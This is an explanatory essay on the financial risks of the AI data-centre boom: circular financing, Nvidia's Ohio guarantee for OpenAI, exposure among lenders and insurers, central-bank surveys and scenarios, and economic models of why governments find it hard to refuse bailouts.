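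That loss is small compared with the profit the chip maker reported. The larger danger is that other people relied on the sales. Shareholders may have paid a high price for the chip maker's shares because its revenue was growing, and banks may have lent to data centres because demand for chips looked strong. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), writes in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand exists.

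The share purchases are too small to explain the whole boom. The $100 billion is a cumulative figure for all these investors, while Nvidia alone sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in a single quarter. Barr noted that the investments are small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets but provide essential funding for the smaller companies that receive them. Those companies eventually need enough paying customers to operate without that funding.

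Guarantees can extend circular financing without any cash changing hands at first. When Nvidia guarantees a campus for OpenAI, it helps create a place to put Nvidia's chips. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that critics called the planned arrangement circular. The guarantee Nvidia then signed is capped at slightly more than the $100 billion of share purchases that Barr counted across the whole group.

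### What would happen if OpenAI stopped paying in Ohio

The Ohio campus, PORTS-Pike, is a project of SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and OpenAI is the planned tenant. In July, James reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus. By August the proposed guarantee had fallen to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The final cap was $105 billion, and Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, adds that the guarantee backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

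Nvidia cut the total it would cover by more than half, but the amount per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July proposal to $24.7 billion in the August deal. If Nvidia backs later phases on similar terms, its exposure will grow again.

The guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains. It takes effect as the leases start and declines over 20 years. A default would probably unfold in this order, which is the usual one for loans to a single project, though the Ohio contracts may differ in detail:

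1. OpenAI misses a rent payment. Nvidia owes nothing yet. It becomes liable only if OpenAI fails to put the missed payment right or becomes insolvent in a way the contract specifies.
2. The project loses its rent but still owes interest. It uses whatever cash it has in reserve, and its owners may put in more money to keep control.
3. The owners or lenders look for another tenant or a buyer. If computing power is still scarce, a hyperscaler might take over the campus on similar terms, and the loss could be small.
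4. If the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to the cap.
5. The money goes to the senior lenders until they have recovered everything, then to the junior lenders, who accepted more risk for a higher interest rate. The owners get anything left over.

Suppose the finished buildings cost $120 billion. The owners put in $20 billion, junior lenders $20 billion and senior lenders $80 billion. OpenAI defaults a few years later, before the project has repaid any of its loans. By then the guaranteed value has fallen to $95 billion, and the campus sells for $60 billion.

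| Who bears the loss | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Junior lenders | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Senior lenders | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nvidia | Nothing | $35 billion |
| **Total** | **$60 billion** | **$60 billion** |

The guarantee moves most of the lenders' share of the loss to Nvidia, and so to its shareholders, without changing the total. A government bailout would similarly move the lenders' losses to taxpayers.

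Nvidia could afford the $35 billion, which is less than half of its operating income in the October quarter. The full $105 billion guarantee would equal about four months of operating income at that rate. If a slump halved hyperscaler orders and cut operating income to about $47 billion a quarter, the full guarantee would equal nearly seven months of operating income.

OpenAI would also be most likely to default during such a slump. Because it rents from several other owners, it would probably miss payments elsewhere if it defaulted in Ohio. Owners of empty data centres would then compete for the same few tenants, and the campus might sell for less than $60 billion.

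The chips and power plants for the site are additional costs, separate from the buildings. In July Nvidia was reportedly discussing a separate $350 billion deal to finance the chips. A guarantee on the buildings does not protect those who finance the chips, which lose value much faster than buildings. SB Energy says it has signed no agreement, even a non-binding one, with any government body to fund the power plants.

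### Where the debt ends up

There can be several intermediaries between a data-centre borrower and the people whose money is at risk. The Federal Reserve finds that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private-debt vehicles hold the riskier debt from data-centre projects. A business development company is an investment fund that lends mainly to smaller firms, and ordinary investors can often buy its shares.

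These funds were under some strain before any AI bust. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Federal Reserve's report, notes that prices of business development companies had recently fallen and that investors were withdrawing more than they put in. The funds were limiting withdrawals. Such limits help a fund avoid selling its loans at whatever price it can get, but investors who can't withdraw remain exposed to any fall in the loans' value.

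Banks are involved at nearly every stage. The Federal Reserve says the largest US banking groups have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, special purpose entities, utilities and private credit funds. This is not an estimate of losses. The total counts a loan to Microsoft the same way as a loan to a start-up cloud company, and it includes utilities, which can usually keep charging their other customers if a data centre closes.

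Banks that lend to private credit funds also have some protection. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of data-centre loans, financed with $6 billion from investors and $4 billion from a bank. If the loans lose 30% of their value, the investors lose half their money, but the bank is still repaid in full. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 60% of their value, which would be an extreme result for a single fund, even in a bad slump.

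Barr nevertheless thinks banks can't count on this separation. In a speech covered by American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, he argued that forces outside banking "can, and eventually will, threaten bank balance sheets". For example, a fund in trouble may draw on its credit lines all at once or sell assets that banks also hold.

Life insurers are a greater worry, because they have less room for losses than an ordinary investment fund. When a fund's loans lose value, its investors bear the loss, but an insurer still owes its policyholders what it promised them. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and owes policyholders $92 billion. If $10 billion of those assets is AI debt that loses 30% of its value, the $3 billion loss removes more than a third of the insurer's $8 billion cushion.

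According to 樊, the Federal Reserve finds that borrowing by the largest life insurers remains high by historical standards. Bloomberg's *Barr Worries Fed Supervision Retreat May Allow Risk to Build* (2025) reported that Barr was already warning of weaknesses in insurance related to private credit in November 2025.

Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, sees life insurers as the most likely route to a rescue. Private credit companies own many AI assets, and their parent firms often own life insurers too. Dayen argues that these parents dump bad loans on the insurers, whose policyholders have the backing of state guaranty funds. Those funds would protect retirees with annuities, not AI companies. But the protection could still help AI borrowers in advance if it made insurers more willing to lend to them.

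The Federal Reserve's estimates make Dayen's route plausible but don't show how large it is, because they include life insurers among the holders of the risky debt without giving an amount for them. A few billion dollars could ruin one weakly capitalised insurer but would hardly matter if spread across the industry.

### Whether the large companies stop losses or spread them

On the more reassuring view, the large companies' income protects lenders. These companies have promised to pay for much of what smaller firms are building, so a failed project reduces the profits of Microsoft or Meta before it hurts a lender. Barr was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom remains limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. The cloud companies' combined investment and borrowing had not yet passed the levels telecom companies reached in the boom that began in 1995.

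The rent also looks manageable. If the leases that have not yet started run for 15 years on average, $1.14 trillion comes to $76 billion a year for the seven companies together. Four hyperscalers alone are spending about $730 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. If demand for AI was lower than expected, they could pay the rent on empty buildings by cutting this spending. But their purchase contracts would limit how quickly they could cut, and Oracle has much less other income than Google or Microsoft.

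But if the hyperscalers protected themselves this way, they would shift losses to developers and suppliers, some of which have borrowed on the assumption that orders would continue. They could remain financially sound in a bust partly because they had caused other companies to fail.

The less reassuring view is that nobody can see all the financial links. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that stress in one area is more likely to spread to another. In a recent Federal Reserve survey, 20 of the 23 market contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system.

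Lenders may cut off sound borrowers when they can't tell which ones are at risk. Suppose ten developers each need to renew a loan, and two of them depend on a tenant that has just failed. Lenders who know which two will refuse only those, but lenders who don't know may refuse all ten, and the eight healthy companies would then run out of cash. Barr warned that selling can get worse in such conditions because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

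Hedge funds could add to the selling, because many invest with borrowed money. When prices fall, their lenders ask for repayment, so the funds sell and prices fall further. 樊 reports that hedge-fund borrowing is at its highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 2013.

In July 2026, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had invested aggressively in AI-related companies, lost 67% in one month, according to Dayen. The fund had been worth $45 billion at its height. It sold nearly all its shares to another private firm, Citadel Securities. Technology shares fell sharply around the same time, but the fund did not need public money to close its positions. This small test is some evidence that markets can absorb the failure of a large AI investor. It is weaker evidence about a crisis in data-centre loans, because they are much harder to sell in a week than shares.

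The large companies earn enough that one failed campus is unlikely to force the government to act. The case for a rescue depends on many projects failing together while even the guarantors are short of income or lenders have stopped trusting sound borrowers. The $3 trillion total is the amount promised, and it doesn't measure how likely those promises are to all fall due at once.

### What outsiders can't learn from the filings

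The seven companies publish their accounts, but several of the firms that depend on them do not. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders cannot use its accounts to check how long it could keep paying rent in Ohio. Filings are also out of date by the time investors read them. Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee seven weeks after the date of the Federal Reserve's chart, and it is unclear whether the chart includes it.

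A company's filing shows who owes a debt, but usually not who holds it now. A bank can make a construction loan and then sell it to a private credit fund, which may pass part of it to an insurer. The accounts also don't show what an empty data centre would sell for if many others were empty too. Meta's judgement that a payment is not probable depends partly on that price, and nobody has yet had to sell a large AI campus in a slump.

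The largest gap in the filings is how likely the guarantees are to come due together. Suppose five companies have each guaranteed a different campus, and each campus has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five companies have to pay is 1 in 100,000. If all five campuses depend on the same tenant and can only fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. Each company could report the same maximum payment in both cases.

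## Central banks' surveys, scenarios and interest-rate decisions

Central banks study the risk of an AI crash by surveying people who work in finance and modelling how a crash would affect the economy. They would also lead the response to a crash, which would call for lower interest rates. In late 2026, though, many Federal Reserve officials were worried about inflation, which calls for higher rates.

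### What the Federal Reserve's contacts fear

Before each half-yearly *Financial Stability Report*, the Federal Reserve asks people at banks and other financial firms which shocks worry them most. In September and October 2026, 20 out of 23 (87%) named AI, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). A year earlier the share was 30%, according to WICPA's *Fed survey*, and the main worry was government policy, including trade, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) put geopolitical risk at the top in its May report.

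| When the Federal Reserve asked | Share naming AI | Most common worry |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 30% | Policy uncertainty |
| March and April 2026 | 50% | Geopolitical risk |
| September and October 2026 | 87% | AI |

With only 23 respondents, each answer moves the result by more than four percentage points. The spring survey must have had a different number of respondents, since half of 23 is not a whole number, so some of the increase may come from asking different people. A change in respondents alone is unlikely to explain a rise from half to nearly nine in ten.

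"AI" also covered several dangers for the contacts: cyberattacks, complicated financing, and a slowdown in AI profits that drags down share prices generally, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. A cyberattack carried out with AI could do great harm without any data-centre company missing a payment, so fewer than 20 of the contacts may fear a financial bust. Twelve of the 23 named a fall in risky assets, 11 named higher long-term interest rates, and 10 each named cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt. They thought cyberattacks and government debt would have the worst consequences, 樊 reports.

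None of this gives the probability of a crash. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes the survey's aim as learning which events would cause most concern "should they occur". Someone who puts the chance of an AI crash at 5% can therefore give the same answer as someone who puts it at 60%. If the 20 people who named AI each thought a crash had a 10% chance, and the other three thought it had none, 87% would still have named AI, but the average estimate across all 23 would be less than 9%.

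Bond investors seem less alarmed. Lenders who expect many defaults demand a wide credit spread, which is the extra interest a company pays compared with the government. In November, spreads on US corporate bonds were still below their long-run median, though they had widened slightly for riskier companies. Lenders may think a crash is unlikely. But spreads would also be narrow if lenders expected the government to cover their losses, as Hayes claims bank loan officers do, so spreads alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

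### From AI shares to everyone else

According to the Bank of England's July 2026 report, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 in June, up from a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 accounts for around half of the world's stock-market value, so about a quarter of that value was in large American AI companies and exposed to a crash in their shares.

In the Bank's scenario, investors lower their expectations of how much AI will raise productivity and profits. US share prices fall 45% over six quarters, credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. This takes 2.2 percentage points off UK GDP.

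A 45% fall is too large to come from AI companies alone. If they make up half the index and every other share keeps its value, AI shares would have to fall by 90%. If other shares fall by 20%, AI shares would still have to fall by 70%. The Bank is therefore modelling a general crash that starts with AI. A milder correction confined to technology companies would do less harm.

Wider credit spreads account for about half of the fall in UK GDP, or 1.1 percentage points, and lower share prices for about 36%, or 0.8 points. A British house builder that had to renew a £100 million loan at a spread 3.5 points higher would pay another £3.5 million a year, even if it had never bought chips or shares in an AI company. It might then build fewer houses, and its suppliers would lose work too.

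The Federal Reserve is concerned about a similar sequence in the United States, where AI investment has been an important source of economic growth this year. If profits are lower than expected, share prices could fall, lenders could tighten credit and companies could cut investment.

The Bank of England found that hedge funds had sharply increased their borrowing to buy shares. If share prices fall, indebted funds could be forced to sell, making the initial fall steeper. They may also have to sell government bonds, so the disruption can spread to markets unrelated to AI.

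Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which small investors buy like ordinary shares, sell automatically. A typical one might work like this:

1. Investors put in $100. The fund borrows another $100 and holds $200 of AI shares, twice its investors' money.
2. The shares fall 10% in a day. The fund now holds $180 of shares and still owes $100, so its investors have $80 left.
3. To get back to twice its investors' money, the fund should hold $160 of shares. It sells $20 worth before the day ends, which pushes prices down further.

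When prices rise, the fund has to buy more shares that day, so it also makes booms steeper. US funds of this kind hold about $200 billion, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds. If they all borrowed as much as the fund in the example, a 10% fall in prices would make them sell about $20 billion of shares that day. That is small for the whole US market but could matter more if the funds all held the same few AI companies.

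### Why UK banks would probably survive

The Bank of England regularly runs stress tests to work out how much banks would lose in a severe recession and whether they would have enough capital left to keep lending. UK banks passed the 2024 and 2025 tests, both of which assumed economic damage at least as bad as in the AI scenario.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, gave MPs a similar assessment on 14 July. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he considered the core banking system resilient and the debts of households and companies "not stretched". Borrowers with modest debts are less likely to default when a recession cuts their income. But he thought the risks had grown since January because of the conflict in the Middle East and the danger of cyberattacks using the newest AI models.

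These findings are good evidence that an AI crash would not necessarily bring down British banks. They are weaker evidence about the United States, where companies and investors have put far more money into AI. 樊 reports that the Federal Reserve also considers American banks resilient, with capital near record levels. But those banks still have sizeable losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose.

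Bank stress tests also can't show what would happen to private credit funds and life insurers. The Bank of England is running a separate exercise on how financial stress would spread through private markets.

Its reassuring result could go out of date quickly. The Bank thought the danger had stayed contained because AI companies owed relatively little at the start of 2026, and it warned that this was changing fast. In December 2025, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to be less than $600 billion in 2028. By the following summer, they expected it to be more than $1 trillion.

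Bailey's committee was meanwhile planning to loosen its leverage ratio requirement, which sets the minimum capital a bank needs for its total assets, however safe they are. MPs asked about the planned cut of 0.2 percentage points, which would reduce the requirement by £2 billion for a bank with £1 trillion of assets. Most of the committee thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Supporters wanted to correct an anomaly that had hit the large domestic lenders, but another member, Stephen Blyth, acknowledged that the change could lead banks to finance more borrowing by investors. Bailey promised more work on that question before the change became final.

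### When governments also need AI to succeed

In the Bank of England's scenario, government debt rises relative to GDP, but investors keep buying US and UK government bonds as usual. The Bank warned that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under strain. The assumption that investors keep buying matters for a bailout because a treasury would normally have to borrow to fund one.

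That assumption is not safe because investors already expect growth from AI to make government debts easier to manage. Bailey told MPs that the UK economy grew by about 2.5% a year before the financial crisis and about 1.5% a year in the 17 years since. He estimated that if it had kept growing at the earlier rate, with the same government policies and shocks, public debt would now be about 10 percentage points lower.

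If investors expect AI to add a percentage point to annual growth and then stop believing it will, they will worry more about government debt in the same months that they sell AI shares. Tax receipts would also fall, and spending on unemployment would rise. A government could still borrow for a rescue, but perhaps at a higher interest rate and with less left for anything else.

### The fall in AI shares in July

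The hedge fund Situational Awareness collapsed in July, after the Bank of England had finished its report. If the fund was still worth its peak of $45 billion at the start of the month, the 67% loss cost its investors about $30 billion. Alphabet's shareholders lost more than 16 times as much in one day in October.

Borrowing can turn an ordinary fall in prices into a loss of that size. A fund that borrows a dollar for every dollar its investors put in loses 67% of their money when the shares it owns fall by about a third, whereas a fund with no debt loses that much only if its shares fall by 67%.

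The fund did not need public money because a private buyer, Citadel Securities, was able and willing to take its shares. In the crash the Bank of England modelled, many funds would need such a buyer at once, and potential buyers would have losses of their own.

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee then left interest rates unchanged in late October, and two members voted to raise them, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Economy Could Be Growing Too Fast for Warsh*. Some investors believe the Federal Reserve will cut rates whenever shares fall sharply. July is one case against that belief, but it is weak evidence because the wider economy was still growing strongly after shares fell.

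### Warsh's three scenarios

In a speech on 16 November, Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, described three ways AI could affect the US economy. His staff had developed them using simplified economic models (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*).

- **AI raises productivity and the gains are widely shared.** Workers and owners of capital both benefit, the economy grows faster than its long-run average, and nearly everyone who wants a job has one.
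- **AI replaces workers.** Growth is still faster than average, but unemployment rises because people who lose their jobs can't easily find others.
- **AI disappoints.** After heavy investment and large gains in share prices, investors expect lower returns and shares fall. The economy slows and unemployment rises. It later recovers, but without the productivity gains.

Kevin Warsh gave no probabilities for the AI scenarios in his speech. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said some other outcome would probably be closer to the truth, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). The speech therefore shows that the Federal Reserve is preparing for an AI bust, not that it expects one.

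In the disappointing outcome, a recession is followed by a recovery and the financial system does not collapse, so lower interest rates and more public spending could be enough without a bailout. These measures could limit unemployment, but they could not produce the productivity gains that investors had paid for.

Demands for public money could also follow if AI succeeds and replaces workers. The government would then be helping people who had lost their jobs, and the AI companies would have profits to tax.

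### Higher interest rates during the boom

Warsh did not discuss inflation in the speech, although many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for raising it. Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reported that inflation had accelerated in October. Many members of the rate-setting committee then signalled support for further interest-rate rises, including one in December.

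Inflation had run at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter, close to the Federal Reserve's 2% target, but a single quarter can be misleading. Inflation over 12 months still includes last spring, when the conflict in the Middle East pushed oil to around $100 a barrel. Rapid economic growth also made officials less worried that higher interest rates would cause a recession.

Warsh has argued in the past that AI will make the economy more efficient, so it can grow without higher inflation and the Federal Reserve can lower interest rates. He and his colleagues could both be right, but about different years, because a data centre under construction needs electricians, steel and transformers now, while any productivity gain comes after it opens and businesses have learned to use it.

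Raising interest rates is a clumsy way to slow data-centre construction. On a $10 billion loan, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point costs $25 million a year. A hyperscaler that expects to earn billions from a new campus is unlikely to cancel it over that cost. A family taking out a $300,000 mortgage would pay about $750 more in the first year and may decide to wait. If AI investment pushes up inflation, much of the slowdown needed to bring it down may fall on people who have nothing to do with AI.

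Higher interest rates are a cost of the boom that the public could bear even without a bust or bailout. They could also help cause a bust, because specialist cloud companies and data-centre developers depend more on loans than the hyperscalers do. The Federal Reserve could then end up cushioning a crash that it had helped to start.

### Could the Federal Reserve cut rates in a bust?

An AI bust would reduce the inflation that had worried the Federal Reserve. By Baker's figures, AI investment is about 3% of US GDP, so halving it would cut demand by 1.5% of GDP, though American output would fall by less because many of the chips are imported. Baker's lower estimate of the fall in household spending, $900 billion a year, would cut demand by another 2.7%, for a total of about 4% of GDP. Companies would compete less for workers, electricity and memory chips, and prices would rise more slowly.

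A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 helps to show how much room this would give the Federal Reserve. It calculates an interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy:

interest rate = r + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here π is inflation and y is how far output is above or below what the economy can sustain, both in percent. The 2 is the inflation target, and r is the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. For an example, 1% is a reasonable value of r. The Federal Reserve doesn't follow the rule mechanically, and the numbers below are not forecasts.

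| Situation | Inflation | Output compared with capacity | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 3% | 1% above | 5% |
| Bust, inflation falls | 2% | 3% below | 1.5% |
| Bust, people expect inflation to last | 4% | 3% below | 4.5% |
| Bust and oil shock | 5% | 3% below | 6% |

In an ordinary bust, the Federal Reserve could cut rates by 3.5 percentage points without giving up its inflation target, which answers the simplest version of the claim that inflation would prevent it from cutting. But if oil prices jumped at the same time, the rate under the interest-rate rule would be higher than in the boom, even with the same rise in unemployment.

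An oil shock was a real possibility in 2026. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June and energy prices fell, but fighting had resumed by the time Bailey spoke to MPs in July. He pointed out that petrol and diesel prices had fallen less than crude oil prices. The Bank of England also warned that countries might be less able to cushion another shock, for example by releasing oil reserves. The United States is less vulnerable than Europe because it exports more energy than it imports, though American drivers still pay more when world prices rise.

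Central banks can disregard an oil shock, since a single jump in prices does not raise inflation year after year. If underlying inflation was 2%, the Federal Reserve could base its decision on that figure and cut interest rates to 1.5% despite the shock. This works only as long as people trust it to keep inflation low. If workers and businesses have seen several bursts of inflation in a few years, they may expect another, so workers may demand higher wages and businesses may raise prices in advance. The Federal Reserve would then have to choose between fighting that inflation and supporting employment.

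Investors could also undo part of a rate cut. The Federal Reserve sets short-term rates, but the rate on a ten-year loan depends on what lenders expect over all ten years. If the Federal Reserve cuts by 1 percentage point for two years, the average short-term rate over the decade falls by only 0.2 points. If the cut makes lenders expect inflation to be 0.5 points higher, the ten-year rate could rise by 0.3 points. Long-term rates were already among the main worries of the Federal Reserve's contacts, and yields on US government bonds had risen significantly since the spring.

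Even a successful rate cut might do little for an AI company in trouble. Suppose a data-centre developer pays 6.5% on its debt when the government pays 5%. In a crash like the one the Bank of England modelled, that gap widens from 1.5 to 5 percentage points. If the Federal Reserve cuts rates by 2 points and the government's borrowing rate falls as much, the developer pays 3% plus 5%, or 8%. That is more than it paid before the crash, although the government and many home buyers pay less. To lower the developer's rate further, a public body would have to lend to it or guarantee its debt, which raises legal questions.

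A central bank can run a short emergency operation even when inflation is high. In autumn 2022, while the Bank of England was raising interest rates to bring down inflation, it bought government bonds for 13 trading days to stop forced sales by pension funds, and later sold the bonds. The Federal Reserve could calm a panic for a few weeks without abandoning its inflation target, but that would not keep an insolvent AI company in business through years of weak demand.

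## Economic models: why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

A government can promise never to rescue AI companies or their lenders. If the companies and lenders believe the promise, they take fewer risks. Once a crisis has begun, though, they have already taken their risks, and a rescue may do less damage than a refusal. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out.

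Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, model an economy where bankruptcy is costly but useful, because it gives managers an incentive to run their firms well. The government would leave private contracts alone if it could bind itself in advance, but without that ability it is tempted to interfere when firms face bankruptcy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, goes further, claiming that no government can credibly renounce in advance its implicit commitment to bail out critical sectors. That is too strong as a general rule, since governments have let large firms fail. The models are more useful for showing when it is hard to refuse a bailout.

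### A game in two stages

In the simplest version, a company moves first and chooses how far to entangle itself with the rest of the economy. If its project fails, the government moves second and decides whether to rescue it. The government acts when

D(e) > C

Here e is how entangled the company is, D(e) is the damage its failure would do to everyone else, and C is what a rescue costs the public.

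Take a company that wants to build a $10 billion data centre. It could borrow from a few funds that can afford to lose the money. Or it could borrow from banks and life insurers, and let its suppliers borrow against its orders. With made-up figures, a failure would cost the public the following:

| | Government refuses | Government rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Company has kept to itself | $1 billion | $4 billion |
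| Company has entangled itself | $7 billion | $4 billion |

The government rescues a company that is entangled with others but not one that isn't. The company can predict this before it borrows, so it chooses to become entangled, and its failure costs the public $4 billion. If the government could bind itself to refuse a rescue, the company would gain nothing from entanglement and the cost would be $1 billion. But once the company is entangled, keeping a promise not to rescue it costs $7 billion, compared with $4 billion for breaking the promise.

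In the game, a company can become entangled without intending to, simply by borrowing from whoever charges least. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused the industry of entangling itself deliberately.

The table leaves out the effect on later crises. If rescuing this company would encourage others to take risks that eventually cost another $5 billion, the full cost of the rescue is $9 billion and the government should refuse. Whether it refuses depends on how much it cares about a crisis that may arrive under another president.

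### The subsidy that comes before any rescue

Firms that expect help behave differently even if no help ever comes. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied state-owned firms under socialism, called this the soft budget constraint. A firm has a soft budget if somebody else, usually the state, will cover what it spends beyond its earnings, and a hard one if nobody will. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) argues that the more likely a firm thinks outside help is, the less attention it pays to prices and costs. The help can be subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit.

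Lenders charge a borrower less interest if they expect it to be rescued. In a hypothetical example, AI companies owe $100 billion and have a 10% chance of default each year, and lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default.

1. Without any prospect of a rescue, lenders expect to lose $100 billion × 10% × 60%, or $6 billion a year. They charge enough extra interest to cover it.
2. If lenders think there is a 50% chance that the government would make them whole after a default, they expect to lose only $3 billion.
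3. Competition between lenders passes the other $3 billion on to the borrowers. They receive this subsidy every year, including years when nobody defaults.

The effect on the interest rate follows from a formula in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, by Farhi and Tirole (2012). If debt pays out with probability λ and the government covers a fraction φ of it otherwise, the guarantee multiplies the gross interest rate (1 plus the rate) by

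λ / [λ + (1 − λ)φ]

An expected loss of 6% means λ = 0.94, and a 50% chance of a full rescue means φ = 0.5, so the factor is 0.94/0.97. If safe debt pays 5%, lenders would charge these companies 11.7% without the prospect of a rescue and 8.2% with it. A data centre that earns 10% a year would cover its interest only at the lower rate, so companies would build it only because lenders expect a rescue.

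Most of this subsidy goes to weak borrowers. If a hyperscaler has a 0.1% chance of default, the same calculation on $100 billion gives $30 million a year, a hundredth as much. A specialist cloud company with no other income gains far more from the hope of a rescue than Microsoft does.

The public pays only if the rescue happens. If the government refuses, the lenders take the loss, having charged too little for the risk. Either way, the unneeded data centres have been built, and the extra debt means a failure would do more damage, which makes the rescue that lenders expected more likely.

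It is hard to tell whether AI borrowers receive such a subsidy today. Digital Finance Analytics' *When Are Banks Too Big To Fail?* quotes a Bank of England review that describes two signs of one in banks: funding costs that are too low, and funding costs that barely respond to risk. The response to risk is the better test. If the chance of default in the example doubled to 20%, the expected loss would rise by $6 billion without the prospect of a rescue but by only $3 billion with it.

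OpenAI's trouble raising money in late 2026 is direct evidence against it having a soft budget constraint, because investors who were sure of a rescue would have demanded less. But a government might protect lenders and still let shareholders lose everything.

### Why it can pay to fail together

Reckless companies may be more likely to get help when there are many of them. Farhi and Tirole explain this with a model of banks that choose between holding cash and borrowing short-term to expand. In a crisis, banks without cash need new loans to continue. The central bank can help by lowering borrowing costs, which in the model includes cutting interest rates, guaranteeing debt and lending against poor collateral.

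Such help reaches borrowers everywhere, including those who use cheap loans for worthless projects, and it encourages more risk-taking later. This harm is roughly the same whether one bank is in trouble or fifty, so the central bank acts only when enough banks need help.

Imagine ten AI companies, and say that cheap money has a fixed cost to the economy of $50 billion. Saving each company brings a benefit of $8 billion. If one company is in trouble, the benefit is too small. If all ten are, it is $80 billion, and the central bank acts. The expected profit of any one company then depends on what the other nine do:

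| | The others hold cash, so no rescue comes | The others borrow heavily, so a rescue comes |
|---|---|---|
| This company holds cash | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| This company borrows heavily | $1 billion | $3 billion |

Each company does better by matching the others, whether they are cautious or borrow. The same companies, with the same technology and the same central bank, can therefore settle into either pattern depending on what they expect, which is called collective moral hazard. In the banking model, the public does best when everyone is cautious, but bankers do best when nobody is.

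In the model, splitting up large banks doesn't help, because rescuing twenty companies with a benefit of $4 billion each still brings a total benefit of $80 billion. It would help only if the failure of a large firm did more harm, or attracted more political attention, than the failure of several small ones of the same total size. A rule that makes firms hold enough cash or limits their short-term debt does work, if it is set before the crisis. Firms then don't need a rescue, so the promise to refuse one is easy to keep.

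If firms fail, they also want to fail at the same time as their rivals, because cheap money arrives only when many firms are in trouble. This makes investments that do badly when everything else does badly more attractive, whereas normally investments that do well at such times are especially valuable. A paper from the Minneapolis Fed illustrates this with banks that can lend to home buyers in Florida or New York, one of which will have many defaults. Without rescues, each bank divides its lending between the two states. If the government rescues banks only when many fail, the banks have a reason to bet on the same state.

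Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail* (2007), reach a similar result by a different argument. Surviving banks can buy the failed ones when few fail, but when many fail, too few buyers remain and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks. A bank must therefore choose between the chance to buy a rival cheaply and the chance to share in a rescue.

In a simple example, two data-centre companies each have a 20% chance of failing. If only one fails, the survivor gains $3 billion by buying the other's campus at a low price. If both fail, a rescue is worth $5 billion to each.

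- If they make unrelated bets, each has a 16% chance of being the lone survivor and a 4% chance of failing along with the other. Its expected gain is 0.16 × $3 billion + 0.04 × $5 billion, or $680 million.
- If they make the same bet, they fail together 20% of the time. The expected gain is 0.2 × $5 billion, or $1 billion.

The banks copy each other because the rescue is worth more than the bargain. If the rescue were worth only $2 billion, unrelated bets would pay better ($560 million compared with $400 million). Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have the strongest incentive to herd, probably because a small bank can't expect a rescue on its own.

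Even if a government can't refuse to rescue all failing firms, it may still be able to refuse some. *Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a tournament in which the state supports the banks that performed best and closes or merges the worst. Each bank then has a reason to outperform the others, even though they all know a rescue is coming. Another option is to help healthy firms buy failed ones. According to Farhi and Tirole's summary of later work by Acharya and Yorulmazer, this has much the same effect as a bailout once the crisis has started, but it gives firms an incentive beforehand to differ from one another.

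### How well models of banks fit AI

This herding is easy to see among specialist AI clouds, which buy similar chips and compete for the same few tenants. Many of them could fail in the same month. But they may make similar choices only because that is where the customers are, not because they hope to be rescued together.

The AI sector's size also fits Farhi and Tirole's model, in which a larger or more influential industry has a wider range of outcomes where the central bank steps in. But the model always has an outcome without a rescue, so size alone doesn't determine whether one happens.

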